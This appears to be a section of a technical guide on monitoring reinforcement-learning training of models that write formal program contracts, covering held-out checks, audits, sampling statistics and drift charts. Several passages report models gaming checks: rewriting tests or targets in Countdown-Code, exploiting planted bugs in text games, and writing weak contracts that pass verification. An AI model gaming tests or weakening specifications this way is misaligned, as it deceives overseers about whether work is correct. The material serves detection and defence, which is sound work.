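The checks described so far can all feed into the reward, and a policy can learn to satisfy any check that raises its reward. A *held-out check* is a measurement kept out of the reward and hidden from the policy. A trainer can build one from human-written contracts or from tests of what the program should do.

### Comparing two contracts by proof

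1. Choose tasks like those the policy will face, and settle any ambiguities in their descriptions.
2. Have one person write a contract for each task and another review it.
3. Store the contracts where no training job, prompt or reward program can read them.
4. At each checkpoint, have the policy write several contracts per task.
5. For each one, use a fixed prover to test whether the generated contract G implies the human contract H, and whether H implies G.

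G implies H if H admits every input-output pair that G admits. The subset reward is based on this comparison. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) splits each direction into two proofs. G implies H if Pre_H ⇒ Pre_G and Post_G ⇒ Post_H, and H implies G if the reverse implications hold.

The table gives the four possible results when H is the faithful contract for Find, which accepts any position of x:

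| G implies H | H implies G | Example of G | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The same clauses in another order | The contracts match |
| Yes | No | Also demands the first position | G is overspecified, or H omits a requirement |
| No | Yes | Demands only a position inside the array | G is too weak, or H asks for too much |
| No | No | Demands the first position, but only for sorted arrays | G has both faults, or reads the request differently |

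The trainer should report all four shares, because the share of weak contracts can fall while the share of overspecified ones rises. Sosso and colleagues point out that two specifications count as equivalent if no program can satisfy either. To guard against such matches, every human contract should come with at least one program that verifies against it.

### When the solver cannot decide

A failed proof doesn't show that two contracts differ. Wang and colleagues' formulas can fail even for equivalent contracts, because they compare postconditions on inputs that the preconditions exclude. Suppose G and H both require x to be in the array, but G's postcondition says "if x is in the array, then `a[i] == x`". The contracts are equivalent even though their postconditions alone are not. Assuming both preconditions during the comparison solves this, but makes it harder to tell which clause caused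 a failure.

The next step is to look for an input-output pair that one contract admits and the other rejects, which would prove that they differ. If the search finds none, a stronger prover may help. In Sosso and colleagues' audit of CLEVER, Claude ran out of time on only 4 of 161 comparisons when given the first prompt. If some comparisons remain undecided, the trainer can report the match rate as a range, as Ye and colleagues do. If 60 of 100 contracts match, 25 don't and 15 are undecided, the match rate lies between 60% and 75%.

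The prover and its limits should stay the same at every checkpoint, because a better prover could otherwise look like a better specification writer.

Proofs also fail when the two contracts use different vocabularies. For a sorting method, one contract might require the input and output to be equal as multisets, while the other defines a recursive `Count` function and requires equal counts for every value. These requirements are equivalent, but proving it takes induction. The prover should be allowed to add lemmas connecting the two definitions, but not to change either contract. Different input and output types cause more trouble, so the task should specify them in advance. If the contracts describe a program's internal state differently, a person has to write the mapping between the two descriptions, preferably before seeing any results.

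### Mismatches that are not the model's fault

A reference records only one reading of a request, so Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every admissible reading of 105 entries that had no match under the previous prompt. Claude wrote 290 candidates, and 15 of them, spread across 11 entries, matched the reference.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) compares generated specifications with the references in VERINA. Of the 188 compared, 150 were equivalent to their references. After manual inspection, the paper attributes 16 of the other 38 to faults in the references and 3 to vague descriptions, so half of the mismatches were not clear errors by the model.

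Human-written contracts contain mistakes even after careful work. For *VeriContest* (2026), a Verus benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems, at least two experts independently reviewed each problem, and a third compared their verdicts. Validation found that 132 specifications (13.1%) needed correction. Wang and colleagues screened 762 reference contracts, selected 61 for review and found probable defects in 36. Restoring a missing guarantee to one of them made it equivalent to 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed against it.

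No single method finds all of these mistakes. Of the 14 errors in *AuXSpec*'s reference problems, human review missed two and proof attempts missed nine. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software repositories, lets the agents under test submit machine-checked proofs that a specification is impossible to satisfy, that several specifications conflict, or that the reference code violates them. These proofs would not reveal a contract that is too weak.

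Correcting the human contracts can itself introduce bias. If reviewers look only at tasks where the policy disagrees with the contract, they will find errors that lowered its score but miss errors that raised it. They should also review a sample of tasks where the two agree, without knowing which tasks were disagreements. After every correction, the trainer should rescore earlier checkpoints against the corrected contract.

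### How many contracts, and at what cost

Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that two computer scientists need about 220 hours to specify 50 entry-level programs, or 4.4 hours per program. *VeriContest* reports about 47 minutes per problem, with two 20-minute construction stages and about seven minutes of expert review. The two figures probably cover different work. At these rates, 100 contracts would take between 78 and 440 hours.

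A small task set can detect only large changes. If a policy's contracts match on 70% of n tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is 6.5 percentage points for 50 tasks, 4.6 for 100 and 2.3 for 400. Using the same tasks at every checkpoint makes smaller changes detectable. If 12 of 100 tasks change from a match to a mismatch between two checkpoints and 4 change the other way, the match rate falls by 8 points, with a standard error of about √(12 + 4) / 100, or 4 points. Treating the checkpoints as unrelated samples would give a standard error of about 6.5 points.

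One attempt per task at each checkpoint is too few, because a trainer could mistake random variation for a change in the policy. When Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex three times on their 581 specification tasks, the overall success rate barely changed (57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6%), but the model succeeded on 237 tasks in some runs and failed on them in others.

### Keeping the tasks out of the training data

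Published benchmarks are risky as held-out specifications because a model may have seen their contracts before training began. Huang and colleagues cite this risk as a reason for caution when comparing their small models with general-purpose ones. New, unpublished contracts for recent tasks are safer.

The split between training and held-out tasks also has to keep related programs on the same side. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma and colleagues say that their DafnyBench split does this for near-duplicates. But they assign each program to a group by hashing its file path together with its specification's signature, so two copies of a program in different files get different groups. The 782 programs formed 782 groups, so the method grouped no near-duplicates.

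The SWE-Proof split is stronger because it separates all but one repository. Six repositories appear only in the held-out set, five appear only in training, and the largest supplies tasks to both. Of the 109 held-out tasks, 62 come from unseen repositories and 47 from the shared one. Reporting results for the two groups separately would show how much of a gain depends on familiarity with a project.

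### Testing contracts against hidden cases

Tests can take the place of human contracts where good records exist of right and wrong behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues' *Verus-SpecGym* takes its tasks from the programming-contest site Codeforces, where the inputs that competitors write to break one another's programs are known as "hacks". Codeforces decides whether each hack is a valid input and whether the attacked program's output is correct. Together with the site's official tests, the hacks provide four groups of cases:

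| Case | What the contract should do | Median number per task |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Accept | 97 |
| Invalid input | Reject | 12 |
| Correct output for a valid input | Accept | 93 |
| Wrong output for a valid input | Reject | 29 |

The model under test writes one predicate for valid inputs and another for correct outputs. The benchmark fixes the input and output types. To convert the original tests to these types, a model wrote a parser and a printer for each task. The researchers kept each pair only if printing a parsed test reproduced the original text exactly.

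For each case, the evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the predicate accepts or rejects it. If Verus can prove neither, the evaluator compiles the predicate into ordinary Rust code and runs it. For example, a `forall` over a limited range becomes a loop. This second step settles many of the output cases, whose conditions are often too complex for the solver.

The model receives three sample cases, all of which its contract should accept, and has 75 minutes and $2.50 per task. A contract succeeds only if it gives the right answer on every case.

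| Model | Right on all cases | Right on the cases it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Three open-weight models | 21.5–25.5% | 24.8–31.8% |

GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 19 points higher without the invalid inputs and wrong outputs. The open-weight models often failed because their contracts did not compile, so a trainer should count those failures separately from misunderstandings of the task. Newer models probably do better than all six.

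Agarwal and colleagues describe three types of failure:

- **Accepting wrong outputs.** One task is to divide a range of integers into pairs with no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, so its contract accepted 3 and 6.
- **Rejecting correct outputs.** In another task, Gemini wrote a complicated condition about unions of intervals that excluded valid answers. Opus passed with a simpler condition.
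- **Missing an assumption about the input.** One task promises that all but at most one of the given rectangles share a point. Two models left this out. Their contracts therefore demand correct results on inputs that the task rules out, and correct code may fail to verify.

The models could often solve a problem even when they specified it incorrectly. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote faulty specifications for 187 tasks on which the researchers could test its code fairly, and it solved 153 of those tasks in Python. It also judged its own contracts unreliably, approving 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test.

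Agarwal and colleagues estimate that most failures would show up with 25 to 50 cases per group. But they based this estimate on failures that the full set of tests caught, so it doesn't cover faults that no test exposes. The tasks are also single-file contest problems, whose rules are unusually explicit.

### Reading proof success beside withheld tests

Hidden tests can also grade the finished software. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, the policy received a real issue from a Python project and had to write both a verified Nagini program that models the required behaviour and a patch to the project. The project's own tests, which the policy never saw, graded the patch. The researchers trained the policy with and without their frozen proof specialist and measured both results eight times on the 109 held-out issues.

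| Run and measure | Start | Best | Last | Trend per step (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With specialist, verified | 76.1% | 88.1% | 87.2% | +0.30 | 0.006 |
| With specialist, issue resolved | 59.6% | 72.5% | 72.5% | +0.29 | 0.0008 |
| Without specialist, verified | 84.4% | 89.9% | 89.9% | +0.09 | 0.15 |
| Without specialist, issue resolved | 62.4% | 68.8% | 63.3% | +0.05 | 0.67 |

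Verification and resolution rose together in the run with the specialist. In the run without it, verification rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, while resolution ended about where it began. That rise in verification is not statistically reliable, so the result does not establish that proofs improved without making the software better. Ma and colleagues also tested each trend separately, not the difference between the two runs.

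The experiment provides little evidence about specification quality. The contracts were frozen, and the audit found almost no altered ones on the held-out issues, so neither curve could reveal specification drift. Nothing checked that the patch behaved like the verified Nagini program, so a policy could improve at one without improving at the other. The parallel rise doesn't show that better proofs caused better patches, because training rewarded both, with a bonus of 3 for resolving an issue, compared with 2 for a full proof. The held-out issues were new to the policy, but it had trained on the same kind of test.

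The same pair of curves would be more informative for a policy that writes its own contracts. If verification rose while resolution stayed flat, the policy might be writing weaker contracts, or it might have become better at writing proofs but no better at coding. The share of its contracts that match human ones would help distinguish these explanations. If that share fell as verification rose, weaker contracts would be the likely cause.

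### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set becomes less useful each time someone uses it to make a decision, such as choosing a checkpoint, even if the policy never sees it. If eight equally good checkpoints have independent measurement errors, the best score will be about 1.4 standard errors above the true rate on average. With 30 checkpoints, it will be about 2.0 standard errors above. For 109 tasks and a true rate of 70%, those gaps are roughly 6 and 9 percentage points. They are smaller in practice because all the checkpoints face the same tasks.

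Ma and colleagues evaluated each run every five steps and picked the best checkpoint from those evaluations. Their main 35B runs lasted 110 to 185 steps, which gave them 22 to 37 chances per run to pick a lucky score. Huang and colleagues used a better method for SpecRL. They saved a checkpoint every ten steps, chose the one with the highest reward on a validation split, and only then ran it on their two outside benchmarks, so the choice could not inflate those scores. Choosing by reward still risks favouring the checkpoint that best exploits flaws in the reward.

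Prompts can also carry information from a benchmark. After Claude's first run on CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues had another copy of Claude derive writing guidelines from its answers. They removed the benchmark's examples from the guidelines, which they then used in the next run on the same entries. The number of faulty specifications that Claude attributed to itself fell from 10 to 2, though some of that improvement may be specific to CLEVER. Reusing the entries was reasonable for an audit of the benchmark, but a trainer who did the same would need new tasks to measure the improvement.

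Splitting the human contracts into a working set, a reserve and a sealed set slows the wear:

1. **Use the working set freely.** Run it at every checkpoint, read the failures and use it to choose a checkpoint. Don't report its score as the final result.
2. **Limit access to the reserve.** Have someone outside the training team run it on a fixed schedule and return only the four shares and the undecided share. Keep individual failures private, and log every run.
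3. **Rotate in one direction.** Replace part of the working set regularly with tasks from the reserve, and write new ones to refill the reserve. Keep some tasks in common so that scores remain comparable. A task that someone has studied should never return to the reserve.
4. **Search for leaks.** Put a unique string in every file of held-out contracts and search the training data and prompts for it. Look for near-duplicates of the tasks as well, since a copied contract may have lost the string.
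5. **Open the sealed set once.** Before doing so, fix the checkpoint, the prover, its time limit, the treatment of undecided cases and the result that would count as a failure. If the result leads to another round of training, move these tasks to the working set and write a new sealed set.

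## Manual audits and tracking specification drift

Held-out contracts and hidden tests cover only the tasks and cases that someone prepared. In a manual audit, people read a random sample of the policy's recent contracts and look for faults of any kind. This takes too long at every checkpoint, so the trainer also needs quicker ways to detect *specification drift*, a change in the quality of generated specifications during training.

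### Choosing auditors and preparing the material

Each contract needs two auditors who can read the specification language and have no stake in the training run. *VeriContest* used four reviewers, each with at least five years' experience in computer science and a strong background in Verus. If a task comes from a specialised field, one auditor should know that field, since a Dafny expert may not notice that a contract misstates a tax rule.

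*AuXSpec* reports an audit that a trainer can copy almost directly. The audit covered two models trained by reinforcement learning, with 50 tasks per model drawn from those where the model's specification had passed the automatic checks. Two reviewers read one specification per task, looking for faults. They could not see which model had written it, what the model judges had decided, or how the tests and proofs had turned out.

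In a training run, the auditors should receive:

- the task as the policy saw it, plus any decisions about ambiguities;
- the specification with all its helper definitions, but without comments that defend it;
- examples of input-output pairs that the contract accepts and rejects.

Auditors should not see the reward or the checkpoint number, because someone who expects late contracts to be worse will search them harder. Shuffling contracts from several checkpoints into one batch also helps reduce this bias. Auditors should read the task and write down its requirements before opening the contract, or they may adopt the contract's interpretation of the task without noticing that there are others.

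The examples need to include inputs just outside the task's stated limits. In the *AuXSpec* audit, 10 of the 100 specifications were faulty, and all ten had a precondition that allowed inputs the task ruled out. Three omitted the guarantee that the answer fits in a 32-bit integer. Random tests against the reference had missed these faults because random inputs rarely reach such limits.

### The scoring sheet

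| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness: does the contract accept wrong outputs? | No | On unusual inputs | On ordinary inputs | An input and a wrong output |
| Overspecification: does it reject right outputs? | No | On unusual inputs | On ordinary inputs | An input and a right output |
| Precondition: does it allow the same inputs as the task? | Yes | Differs on unusual inputs | Differs on ordinary inputs | An input on the wrong side |
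| Faithfulness: does it describe the requested task? | Yes | The request is unclear | No | The requirement it misses or contradicts |

An audit sheet that asked only about vacuous contracts would miss most weak ones. Yan and colleagues analysed 115 failures and classed 60 as weak specifications and 4 as trivial. The other 51 could not be verified. Auditors also need a list of the language's pitfalls. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. Sosso and colleagues found hazards of this kind in 48 of the 80 flawed CLEVER references.

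Others can check an auditor's score if the auditor gives evidence for it. In *SpecSyn* (2026), participants gave anonymised specifications an overall rating from 1 to 5, and the reference specifications did not score significantly higher than the generated ones. The generated specifications may have been just as good, but ratings alone can't rule out that the participants missed faults.

Before starting, auditors should practise on contracts with known faults. The annotators for *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), who checked summaries against documents, studied worked examples and had to pass a quiz on hard cases. They could also mark a case as ambiguous, as auditors can in the last row of the sheet. The trainer should decide in advance which scores make a contract faulty, because the arithmetic below treats each contract as either faulty or not.

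### Double marking and disagreements

Both auditors should score each contract without seeing the other's marks. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), a second expert reviewed and refined the first expert's annotations, and the final version kept 93.5% of the marked text. The first annotations may have been good, but a reviewer who starts from someone else's marks may also change too little.

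Double marking 140 contracts takes two auditors 33 to 70 hours in total if each review takes 7 to 15 minutes, the times reported for *VeriContest* and CLEVER. A faster option is to have both auditors review only some of the contracts. The *AuXSpec* reviewers read 60 each, with 20 in common, and agreed on all 20. That is encouraging, but with so few shared contracts the disagreement rate could still be as high as 14%. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), three people judged translations of mathematical statements into Lean, and pairs of reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of cases.

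The trainer should report kappa as well as raw agreement. For a property that *SWE-Proof* calls completeness, pairs of judges agreed 94% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.54. One verdict was so common that judges voting at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 87% of the time.

To settle a disagreement:

1. Run the contract on the disputed example. This shows whether the contract accepts it.
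2. If the auditors disagree about what the task requires, ask a third person who hasn't seen their scores.
3. If the request really is unclear, count the contract separately and clarify the task.

The auditors' original scores should stay on file, because agreement reached by discussion doesn't measure how reliable the auditors were. Discussion is still useful, since it settled *VeriContest*'s last 21 disputed cases, 10 of which turned out to have incomplete postconditions.

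### How many contracts to read

If a share p of all contracts is faulty, a random sample of n contains no faults with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest fault rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect.

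| Contracts read, all without faults | The fault rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the five tasks that Tan inspected had all been clean, they would have proved very little.

These figures assume independent draws, so the auditors should read only one contract per task. If they read eight per task and the correlation between faults within a task is 0.5, 59 contracts carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Finding no faults in that sample would not rule out a fault rate of 20%.

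An audit that allows no faults also often fails a good policy. A policy with faults in 1% of its contracts fails a 59-contract audit 45% of the time. Reading 124 contracts and tolerating two faults gives the same protection against a 5% fault rate, but fails this policy only 13% of the time. Factories inspect goods in this way, and *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines such a plan by its sample size and the number of faults it tolerates. The trainer has to choose both numbers before reading any contracts, because the guarantee no longer holds if they keep reading until the fault rate looks acceptable.

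Detecting a change takes more contracts. For fault rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, each checkpoint needs about

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 140 contracts at each checkpoint. Small changes are impractical to detect, since telling 6% from 8% takes 2,554 contracts per group, according to the statistics software JMP. If large earlier audits have already fixed the baseline at 5%, the new checkpoint can be compared with that figure alone, a case that NIST's *Sample sizes required* covers. About 53 contracts are then enough to detect a rise to 15%.

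### Correcting for faults that auditors miss

Careful experts miss faults in formal statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 Lean statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth. AI models then audited the statements in three rounds and found mistakes in 11 of them.

The trainer can test auditors in the same way as critics, by adding contracts known to be faulty or good to the batch. The share of known faults that the auditors report is their *sensitivity*, and the share of good contracts that they pass is their *specificity*. The corrected fault rate is

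(reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to model judges. If auditors report faults in 6% of contracts, catch 80% of the known faults and never flag a good contract, the corrected fault rate is 7.5%. If they wrongly flag 2% of good contracts, the corrected rate is 5.1%.

If auditors never raise false alarms and report no faults in a sample, the upper limit on the fault rate has to be divided by their sensitivity. With 80% sensitivity, the limit for 59 clean contracts is 6.2%, and it takes 74 to get below 5%. With 20% sensitivity, the limit for 59 is 25%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge with about 20% sensitivity that reported no faults in one set of conversations. The paper concludes that such a result can't bound the true rate without separate human data.

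The correction adds its own uncertainty. If auditors catch 32 of 40 known faults, their true sensitivity could be between about 65% and 90%, so a reported fault rate of 6% could mean a true rate of 6.7% to 9.2%, even before sampling error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when a judge is weak, because the denominator approaches zero. Old calibration data is also valid only if the judge performs equally well on a new model's output. The trainer should therefore include fresh known faults in each audit and take them from real contracts, because auditors will spot an obvious fault like `ensures true` every time and seem more sensitive than they are.

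To tell whether two checkpoints differ, it's better to have the same auditors mark both in one shuffled batch than to correct two separate audits. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two groups of model responses separately, and the difference between them could have been anything from −15 to +20 percentage points.

The overlap between two searches gives another rough estimate of the total number of errors. If one search finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and both find *c* of the same errors, the total is about *ab/c*. In *AuXSpec*'s reference problems, human review found 12 errors and proof attempts found 5, with 3 in common, so the estimate is 12 × 5 / 3 = 20, six more than the two methods found together. The formula assumes that the searches miss errors independently, which is doubtful here because some errors can't show up in a proof. If two auditors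 notice the same obvious errors, the estimate will be too low.

### Adding suspicious outputs without biasing the estimate

A random sample may contain few of the outputs most likely to be faulty. The trainer will also want to read contracts that earn high rewards, are unusually short or follow a newly common pattern. To do this without distorting the fault rate:

1. Before the audit, write a rule that puts every output into exactly one group, such as "suspicious" or "ordinary".
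2. Draw a random sample within each group.
3. Multiply each group's fault rate by that group's share of all outputs, and add the results.

Zhang and colleagues' data show how much the weighting matters. Their system produced 198 Lean statements that compiled, of which two model judges accepted 131 and rejected 67. People checked a random 70 of the accepted statements and found 3 unfaithful, then checked all 67 rejected ones and found 54 unfaithful. Simply pooling the checks gives 57 faults in 137, or 42%. The weighted estimate is

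(131 × 3/70 + 54) / 198 ≈ 30%

The ordinary group still needs a large sample. If it contains 95% of outputs and auditors find no faults in a sample of 70, up to 4% of all outputs could still be faulty. Auditors may also choose outputs to read on a hunch, but faults found that way should not count towards the estimate.

### Signals to plot between audits

The trainer should calculate these signals on the same tasks at every checkpoint, so that a change in the mix of tasks doesn't look like drift.

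| Signal | Worrying change | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses per contract | Fewer postconditions or more preconditions | The policy dropped redundant clauses |
| Length of contracts and code | A sudden fall | The policy writes more concisely |
| Similarity between outputs | A steady rise | The policy settled on a consistent style |
| Share of contracts at least as strong as fixed references | A fall | The references demand too much |
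| Gap between reward and held-out score | A widening gap | The policy overfitted the training tasks |

Clause counts should leave out redundant clauses, since policies sometimes pad their contracts.

Length and similarity gave early signs of trouble in Tan's first Dafny run. Tan measured similarity to each task's final answer, which is possible only after training ends. During a run, the trainer can instead compare each answer with the previous checkpoint's answer and with answers to other tasks.

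The last signal works only if the held-out score measures something different from the reward. At Tan's best checkpoint, mean reward was almost the same on training tasks (0.595) and held-out tasks (0.581). The held-out tasks came from the same source and had similarly weak contracts, so the policy could exploit them just as easily. Scoring the same answers with hidden tests would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

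### Control charts and the cost of looking often

A *control chart* separates ordinary variation from a change worth investigating. It shows a signal over time, with a centre line at the baseline and limits three standard deviations above and below it. For a share p̄ measured on n tasks, the limits are

p̄ ± 3·√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

If 60% of contracts on 200 tasks are normally as strong as their references, the limits are about 50% and 70%. For lengths and clause counts, the trainer can estimate the standard deviation by sampling the starting model several times. A point outside the limits should prompt an audit, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because training is supposed to change the policy's output. If the audit finds no problems, the trainer can set a new baseline.

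Even with no real change, about 0.27% of points fall outside the limits. Five independent signals at 50 checkpoints give 250 points, so the probability of at least one false alarm is 49%.

These limits are also slow to catch a small, lasting change. If a signal drops by one standard deviation and stays there, only 2.3% of later points fall below the lower limit, so the alarm takes 44 checkpoints on average. A *cumulative sum* is faster. At each checkpoint, the trainer adds the signal's distance below the baseline, in standard deviations, to a running total, subtracts 0.5, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The same drop then raises the total by about 0.5 per checkpoint, so a threshold of 5 triggers an alarm after roughly ten checkpoints.

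Repeated audits carry a similar penalty. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 40% risk of at least one. Using a 0.5% risk for each test keeps the total below 5%, but detecting a rise from 5% to 15% then takes about 238 contracts per checkpoint instead of 140. It usually makes sense to schedule a few large audits and use the charts to decide when to add another.

### Planting tasks with known weaknesses

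A planted task contains a weakness that the trainer put there on purpose. Tan's cowbell contract would be a suitable template, because a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. The trainer keeps the full contract and a set of tests hidden. If the policy submits a program that always returns 0, it has exploited the weakness.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems built on this principle. The problems cover 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has a checker that the exploit can fool, and a secure checker provides the true result. In an early version, many programs that passed only the exploitable checker were honest attempts with bugs rather than cheating. To distinguish bugs from cheating, the trainer can measure how often the policy writes incorrect programs on similar tasks that have hidden tests but no planted weakness.

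A contract that no program can satisfy avoids this ambiguity, because any accepted proof reveals tampering or a gap in the verifier. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach in an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, whose altered tests no honest program can pass. Such contracts can't reveal whether the policy exploits weak contracts, so the trainer also needs tasks with weak contracts.

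Finding that a model doesn't exploit one weakness is poor evidence that it won't exploit others. Roth and colleagues planted shortcuts in 21 text-based games and automatically recorded when a model used one. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden file containing the solution, but it exploited a planted bug in 28% of its runs. Across five models, cheating generally became more common as the games got harder. Audit tasks with planted flaws should therefore vary in difficulty and include missing clauses, narrow preconditions and leaked solutions. Some of the cases recorded in the games may be innocent, since a model might open a file out of curiosity and the prompts did not forbid it.

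If the policy writes its own contracts, the trainer can insert pairs of programs that do the same thing, one easy to verify and one hard. A faithful contract is the same for both. If the policy regularly omits a clause only for the hard program, proof difficulty is influencing its contracts.

Planted tasks must never affect training, because rewarding success on them would teach the policy to exploit weaknesses, and penalising success might teach it to recognise planted tasks. EleutherAI lists the value of such tasks for monitoring as an open question, so they should supplement audits.

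### Countdown-Code and the reuse of tainted data

Faulty answers from one run can affect later models, because trainers often fine-tune new models on answers that passed a check. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how few bad examples it takes to cause trouble. In its puzzle, a model combines given numbers to reach a target. One file contains the numbers and the target, another contains the test, and the model can edit both. It can solve the puzzle, rewrite the test to accept anything, or change the target to a number it can reach, which is much like weakening a contract.

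The researchers collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those passed by cheating, and the filter kept them because it checked only whether answers passed. The researchers then trained eight smaller models with reinforcement learning, both with and without first fine-tuning them on these answers.

Without the fine-tuning, two of the eight models learned to cheat. With it, the models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but several started cheating within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated before, ended up cheating in over 96% of its answers. But Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after fine-tuning, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

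In a second test, three small models were fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Cheating started latest with the 5% mixture, and in two of the models it also levelled off at a lower rate. The test had no group fine-tuned only on clean data, which matters because Qwen2.5-3B cheated in about 60% of its answers without fine-tuning, compared with about 19% after the 5% mixture. Bad examples therefore can't explain all of the cheating.

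Removing the cheats before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy. Penalising detected cheating during reinforcement learning also worked fairly well. Adding a strict warning against cheating to the prompt stopped it but reduced correct solutions to zero.

A small audit could easily have missed the bad data. If 1.2% of answers are cheats, a random sample of 59 has only a 51% chance of containing at least one, and a 95% chance requires a sample of 249. A comparison with the original files exposes these cheats, but weak contracts would be harder to filter out.

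### What to do when an audit finds a problem

The trainer should set the thresholds for action before the run, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. A single mild fault within the tolerated number needs only a record and a repair. More faults than that, a vacuous contract that earned full reward, or a clear rise in exploits on planted tasks should trigger the following steps:

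1. **Pause the run.** Save the weights, the logged outputs and the exact version of every check.
2. **Find where the problem began.** Audit logged contracts from earlier checkpoints, halving the range each time. If the fault persists once it appears, five audits can locate its start among 32 checkpoints. Return to the last checkpoint that passes, which may be well before the first alarm.
3. **Repair the check.** Test the new version on the faulty contracts and on good ones. If training resumes with the old check, the same fault will probably return. The developers of *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also had an agent attack their training environments, and it found many exploits that they had not seen during training.
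4. **Remove tainted data.** Run the repaired check on everything that reuses the policy's output, including fine-tuning sets, pools of seed specifications and examples in prompts. For *IQuest-Q1* (2026), developers excluded confirmed cases of cheating from training and could flag suspicious ones for further review.
5. **Audit again.** Use new tasks, and include known faults of the kind that got through. Wait until the policy has trained for at least as long as the fault originally took to appear, because a checkpoint from before the problem will pass whether or not the repair works.

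## Which checks stay informative once the model is trained against them

Suppose 40% of the contracts a policy writes are weak. The trainer adds to the reward a check that catches 95% of the weak ones and never rejects a good one. Of every 100 contracts, 60 good ones and 2 weak ones now pass, so about 3% of the passing contracts are weak.

The contracts that pass still need proofs. Suppose the policy proves 90% of the weak ones and 30% of the strong ones, and each round of training makes a contract more common in proportion to how often its proof succeeds. The odds that a passing contract is weak then triple every round:

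odds after n rounds = (2/60) × (0.9/0.3)ⁿ

Over five rounds, the weak share rises to 9%, 23%, 47%, 73% and then 89%. If the check is retested on contracts saved from before training, it still catches 95% of the weak ones. But it catches almost none of the weak contracts the policy writes now, because training has removed the kinds it could catch and made the other kinds more common.

This result depends on the check missing the same contracts every time, as a fixed rule does. If every weak contract instead had a fresh 5% chance of slipping through each time the policy wrote it, training would remove weak contracts:

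| Rounds of training | Weak share if the same contracts always slip through | Weak share if misses are random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 23% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 47% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 73% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 89% | below 0.01% |

If the check misses weak contracts at random, a weak contract earns a reward only 4.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.9), compared with 30% for a strong one. The miss rate measured before training is the same whether the misses are random or systematic, so a trainer can't use it to predict how the check will fare. Whether some kind of weak contract reliably gets past the check matters more.

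If one does, a more accurate check only delays the decline. Cutting the fixed rule's misses from 5% to 0.5% delays it by about two rounds. Narrowing the gap in proof difficulty between weak and strong contracts helps more. If the policy could prove strong contracts 60% of the time, the weak share after five rounds would be 20%. If proof success had no effect on which contracts the policy learned to write, the share would stay at 3%.

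The model is optimistic in assuming that the policy never invents a new kind of weak contract, and pessimistic in assuming that it never gets better at proving strong ones. It also assumes a fresh proof attempt each round, as if a fixed prover supplied the proofs. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result that suggests a slower decline. With a pass-or-fail reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, training that reaches its optimum makes accepted answers more common without changing their relative odds. If each answer is a contract together with its proof, 9% of accepted answers would be weak at the start, and that share would never change. The share grows beyond 9% only if the policy learns which contracts to write faster than it learns to reproduce their proofs. Real training probably falls somewhere between this result and the model's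 prediction.

Researchers first studied this kind of decline in detail with *reward models*, networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model to stand in for human judgement and trained others to imitate it. As a policy optimised an imitation, the score the original gave it rose at first and then fell. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting model did not measurably improve that score at a given distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far training should go, given the number of human comparisons behind the reward. These curves describe learned scores, so they can't predict when a rule about contracts will fail.

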